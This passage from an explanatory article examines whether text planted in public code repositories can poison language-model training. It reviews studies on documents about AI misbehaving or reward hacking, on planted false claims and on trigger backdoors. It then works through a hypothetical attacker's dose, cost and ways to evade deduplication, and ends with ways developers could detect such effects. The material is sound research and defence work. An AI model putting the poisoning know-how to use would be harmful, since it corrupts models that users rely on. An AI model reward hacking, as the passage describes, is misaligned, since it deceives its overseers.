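| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to scenarios no document covered, while the effect of documents about bad behaviour was small and did not carry over.

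Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same chatbot training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the model with the usual text and 9% for the one with good examples. The model with bad examples also behaved better than the one with the usual text. The researchers suggest that including a lot of bad behaviour in early training can make it easier to correct later. Planting such text to make models worse could therefore make them behave better.

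These are small models by current standards, and the team trained each version only once because of the cost. Each question offered only two answers, so the results show which action a model picks from a list, not what it would do with real tools.

Other teams have found related effects in later stages of training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work on documents that discuss whether Anthropic's model Claude cheats on its training tasks but don't show it cheating. Such documents could make a model cheat more or less. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the principles in those documents.

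In all three studies, the text was written deliberately and the researchers controlled how much of it went into training. The studies show that descriptions can change a model's behaviour, which makes it more believable that a description of a program could change what a model says about the program, but they don't show that a few READMEs would be enough.

### The dose in The Stack

Version 3 of The Stack has 4.9 trillion tokens in its training set. If 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each were enough, Felix would need 250,000 tokens, or about 5 in every 100 million. If his READMEs had to make up 0.1% of the training set, he would need 4.9 billion tokens, which is more than many programming languages have in it.

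The percentages in the belief experiments are misleading, however, because some of the teams taught many things at once. Dividing each dose by the number of claims or scenarios gives a more useful comparison:

| Experiment | Total dose | Taught together | Tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million tokens (0.1%) | 100 comparisons | about 1 million |
| Slocum and colleagues, when belief appeared | 1 to 5 million tokens | 1 fact | 1 to 5 million |
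| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens (1%) | 2,671 scenarios | about 2 million |

The first and last rows assume the researchers divided the text evenly. Only Slocum and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of text that works, so the rows may agree partly by luck. Still, a few million tokens per claim is a much smaller requirement than 0.1% of a corpus.

The next table applies these estimates to version 3, using READMEs of 500 tokens.

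| If a claim needs | Tokens | READMEs | Share of version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 1,000 tokens | 250,000 | 500 | 0.000005% |
| 1 to 5 million tokens | 1 to 5 million | 2,000 to 10,000 | 0.00002% to 0.0001% |
| 0.1% of the corpus | 4.9 billion | 9.8 million | 0.1% |

One person could manage the first row. The second is on the scale of the 10,000 copied repositories that Orchid found. Almost no one could manage the third.

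#### Number or share

If Felix's success depends on his files' share of the corpus, every clean file that other people publish makes his task harder, and a corpus of trillions of tokens is fairly safe because of its size. If it depends on the number of his files, the clean files make no difference, and a larger corpus may even help him because its builder has to accept text from more places.

Zhang and colleagues defend the feasibility of 0.1% by citing an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before dataset builders copy it, or as much as 0.27% of the corpus they drew on. But the attacker would have to vandalise a large part of Wikipedia at the right time. The 2025 result shows that an attack doesn't need to be on that scale, at least for triggers.

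Whether the share or the number of an attacker's documents is the better guide probably depends on the claim. A larger corpus would contain more pages about Texas, and so more text contradicting "Texas is smaller than California". An attacker would have to add more documents to keep up, so their share of the corpus would be a reasonable guide. Competing text about Harbourtide would hardly grow, so a fixed number of documents seems the better guide there.

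No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and applying it to The Stack requires a large extrapolation. The Stack's training set is about 19 times larger than the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, so 250 documents would make up a far smaller share of it than any they tested. A general-purpose model would also mix The Stack with other sources.

### What weakens a planted claim

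Removing duplicates after the poison was added would have ruined Zhang and colleagues' attempt to teach false comparisons, because only a tiny fraction of the poisoned text would have remained. They wrote 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons, or 4,000 distinct conversations. Each was a few sentences long, so they must have repeated them hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. The 250 documents in the later study would be more likely to survive duplicate removal, since each had its own random text, though a filter for gibberish might catch them.

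Felix would face the same problem if he uploaded one README 2,000 times. To keep them all, he would need each version to differ from every other in roughly a sixth of its wording, or less if the changes are scattered. Having a language model write the 2,000 versions would cost about $4 at most, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Machine-written documents tend to repeat themselves in other ways. Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their own data. A dataset builder could search for odd repetitions like this across files that are not near-duplicates, but none of The Stack's rules do this.

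Stars would add little to Felix's costs. They apply to a whole repository, so a star threshold doesn't limit how many Markdown files one project can supply. Putting all the files in one repository could make them less effective, though, because Version 3 groups files by repository and a model might train on the whole set in a few steps. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when each step contained many of them. They suspect that a model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps.

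#### Contradicting sources

Slocum and colleagues found that a claim is easier to teach a model when it conflicts less with what the model has already learned. Before training, they measured how probable each false answer already was for the model. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of their tests.

When training documents disagree, a model may tend towards the claim that appears more often. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, and other work in which models favoured sources that looked reliable. Their own results gave little support to the second idea. If frequency matters most, Mara's single README is a weak defence against 2,000 of Felix's. A few hundred independent reviews with measured errors would be a better defence, but obscure programs rarely have such reviews.

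#### Later training

Later training weakened some effects and left others almost intact. The model that switched to German gradually stopped doing so as it trained on clean text. The false comparisons persisted through ordinary chatbot training, perhaps because nothing in that training concerned printers or the size of Texas. Such training wouldn't cover Harbourtide either, because developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions, and have no reason to include the accuracy of a tide program.

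The effect of a document also depends on when the model sees it in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of basic training, a tenth of the amount they used when they spread the examples throughout. A README that passes a strict quality filter might therefore influence a model more than its length suggests if the developers save their best data for the end, as SmolLM2's developers did.

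Modern chatbot training is longer and more varied than the training in these studies. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training.

### Recognising a case in a released model

In all these experiments, the researchers put the text directly into their own training data rather than publishing it on GitHub and waiting for a developer to collect it. To show that publishing on GitHub can work, researchers would have to show that the text got through the developer's data selection, that it changed the model, and that the change survived until release.

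Such cases are easy to misread because many chatbots search the web while answering. One of them could repeat Felix's claim on the day he publishes it without having learned it in training, much as Claude Code repeated a malicious README in Island's test. If the claim came from search, deleting the README would usually stop the chatbot from repeating it once search engines registered the change, but a claim learned in training would remain until the developer replaced the model.

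Suppose Felix adds an arbitrary detail to his README, that he checked Harbourtide against 412 harbours. The table ranks the evidence a model might then provide, from weakest to strongest.

| What somebody observes | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A chatbot with web search repeats the claim | The search found the page |
| A model without search says Harbourtide is accurate to within seconds | It may have learned the claim or guessed it |
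| A model without search gives the figure of 412 harbours | It probably learned the claim from text somewhere |
| The model's published corpus also contains the README | The README is a likely source |
| A model trained without the README doesn't give the figure | The README caused the answer |

Dates can rule out a source. The crawl for version 3 of The Stack ended on 7 August 2025, so a claim Felix first published in September 2025 can't have reached a model through that version. For most commercial models, outsiders can't get past the third row because the training data is secret.

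Some people write openly for future models. Tice and colleagues thank Aaron Silverbook and a group called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which they used in some of their experiments. This is good evidence that such writing can get into a training run, but because the researchers added the stories on purpose, it is weak evidence about whether text left in a public repository for a crawler to find would get in too. Li and colleagues also deliberately trained a model on documents about a model's principles, but they wrote those documents themselves.

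Developers could produce much better evidence themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs, in varying amounts, and check which ones remain at the end of training. The same method would work for claims. A developer could invent four programs, describe them in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different READMEs respectively, and ask the finished model how accurate each program is. To measure the effect of contradiction, the developer could add a second set of programs and also give each one a single honest README like Mara's.
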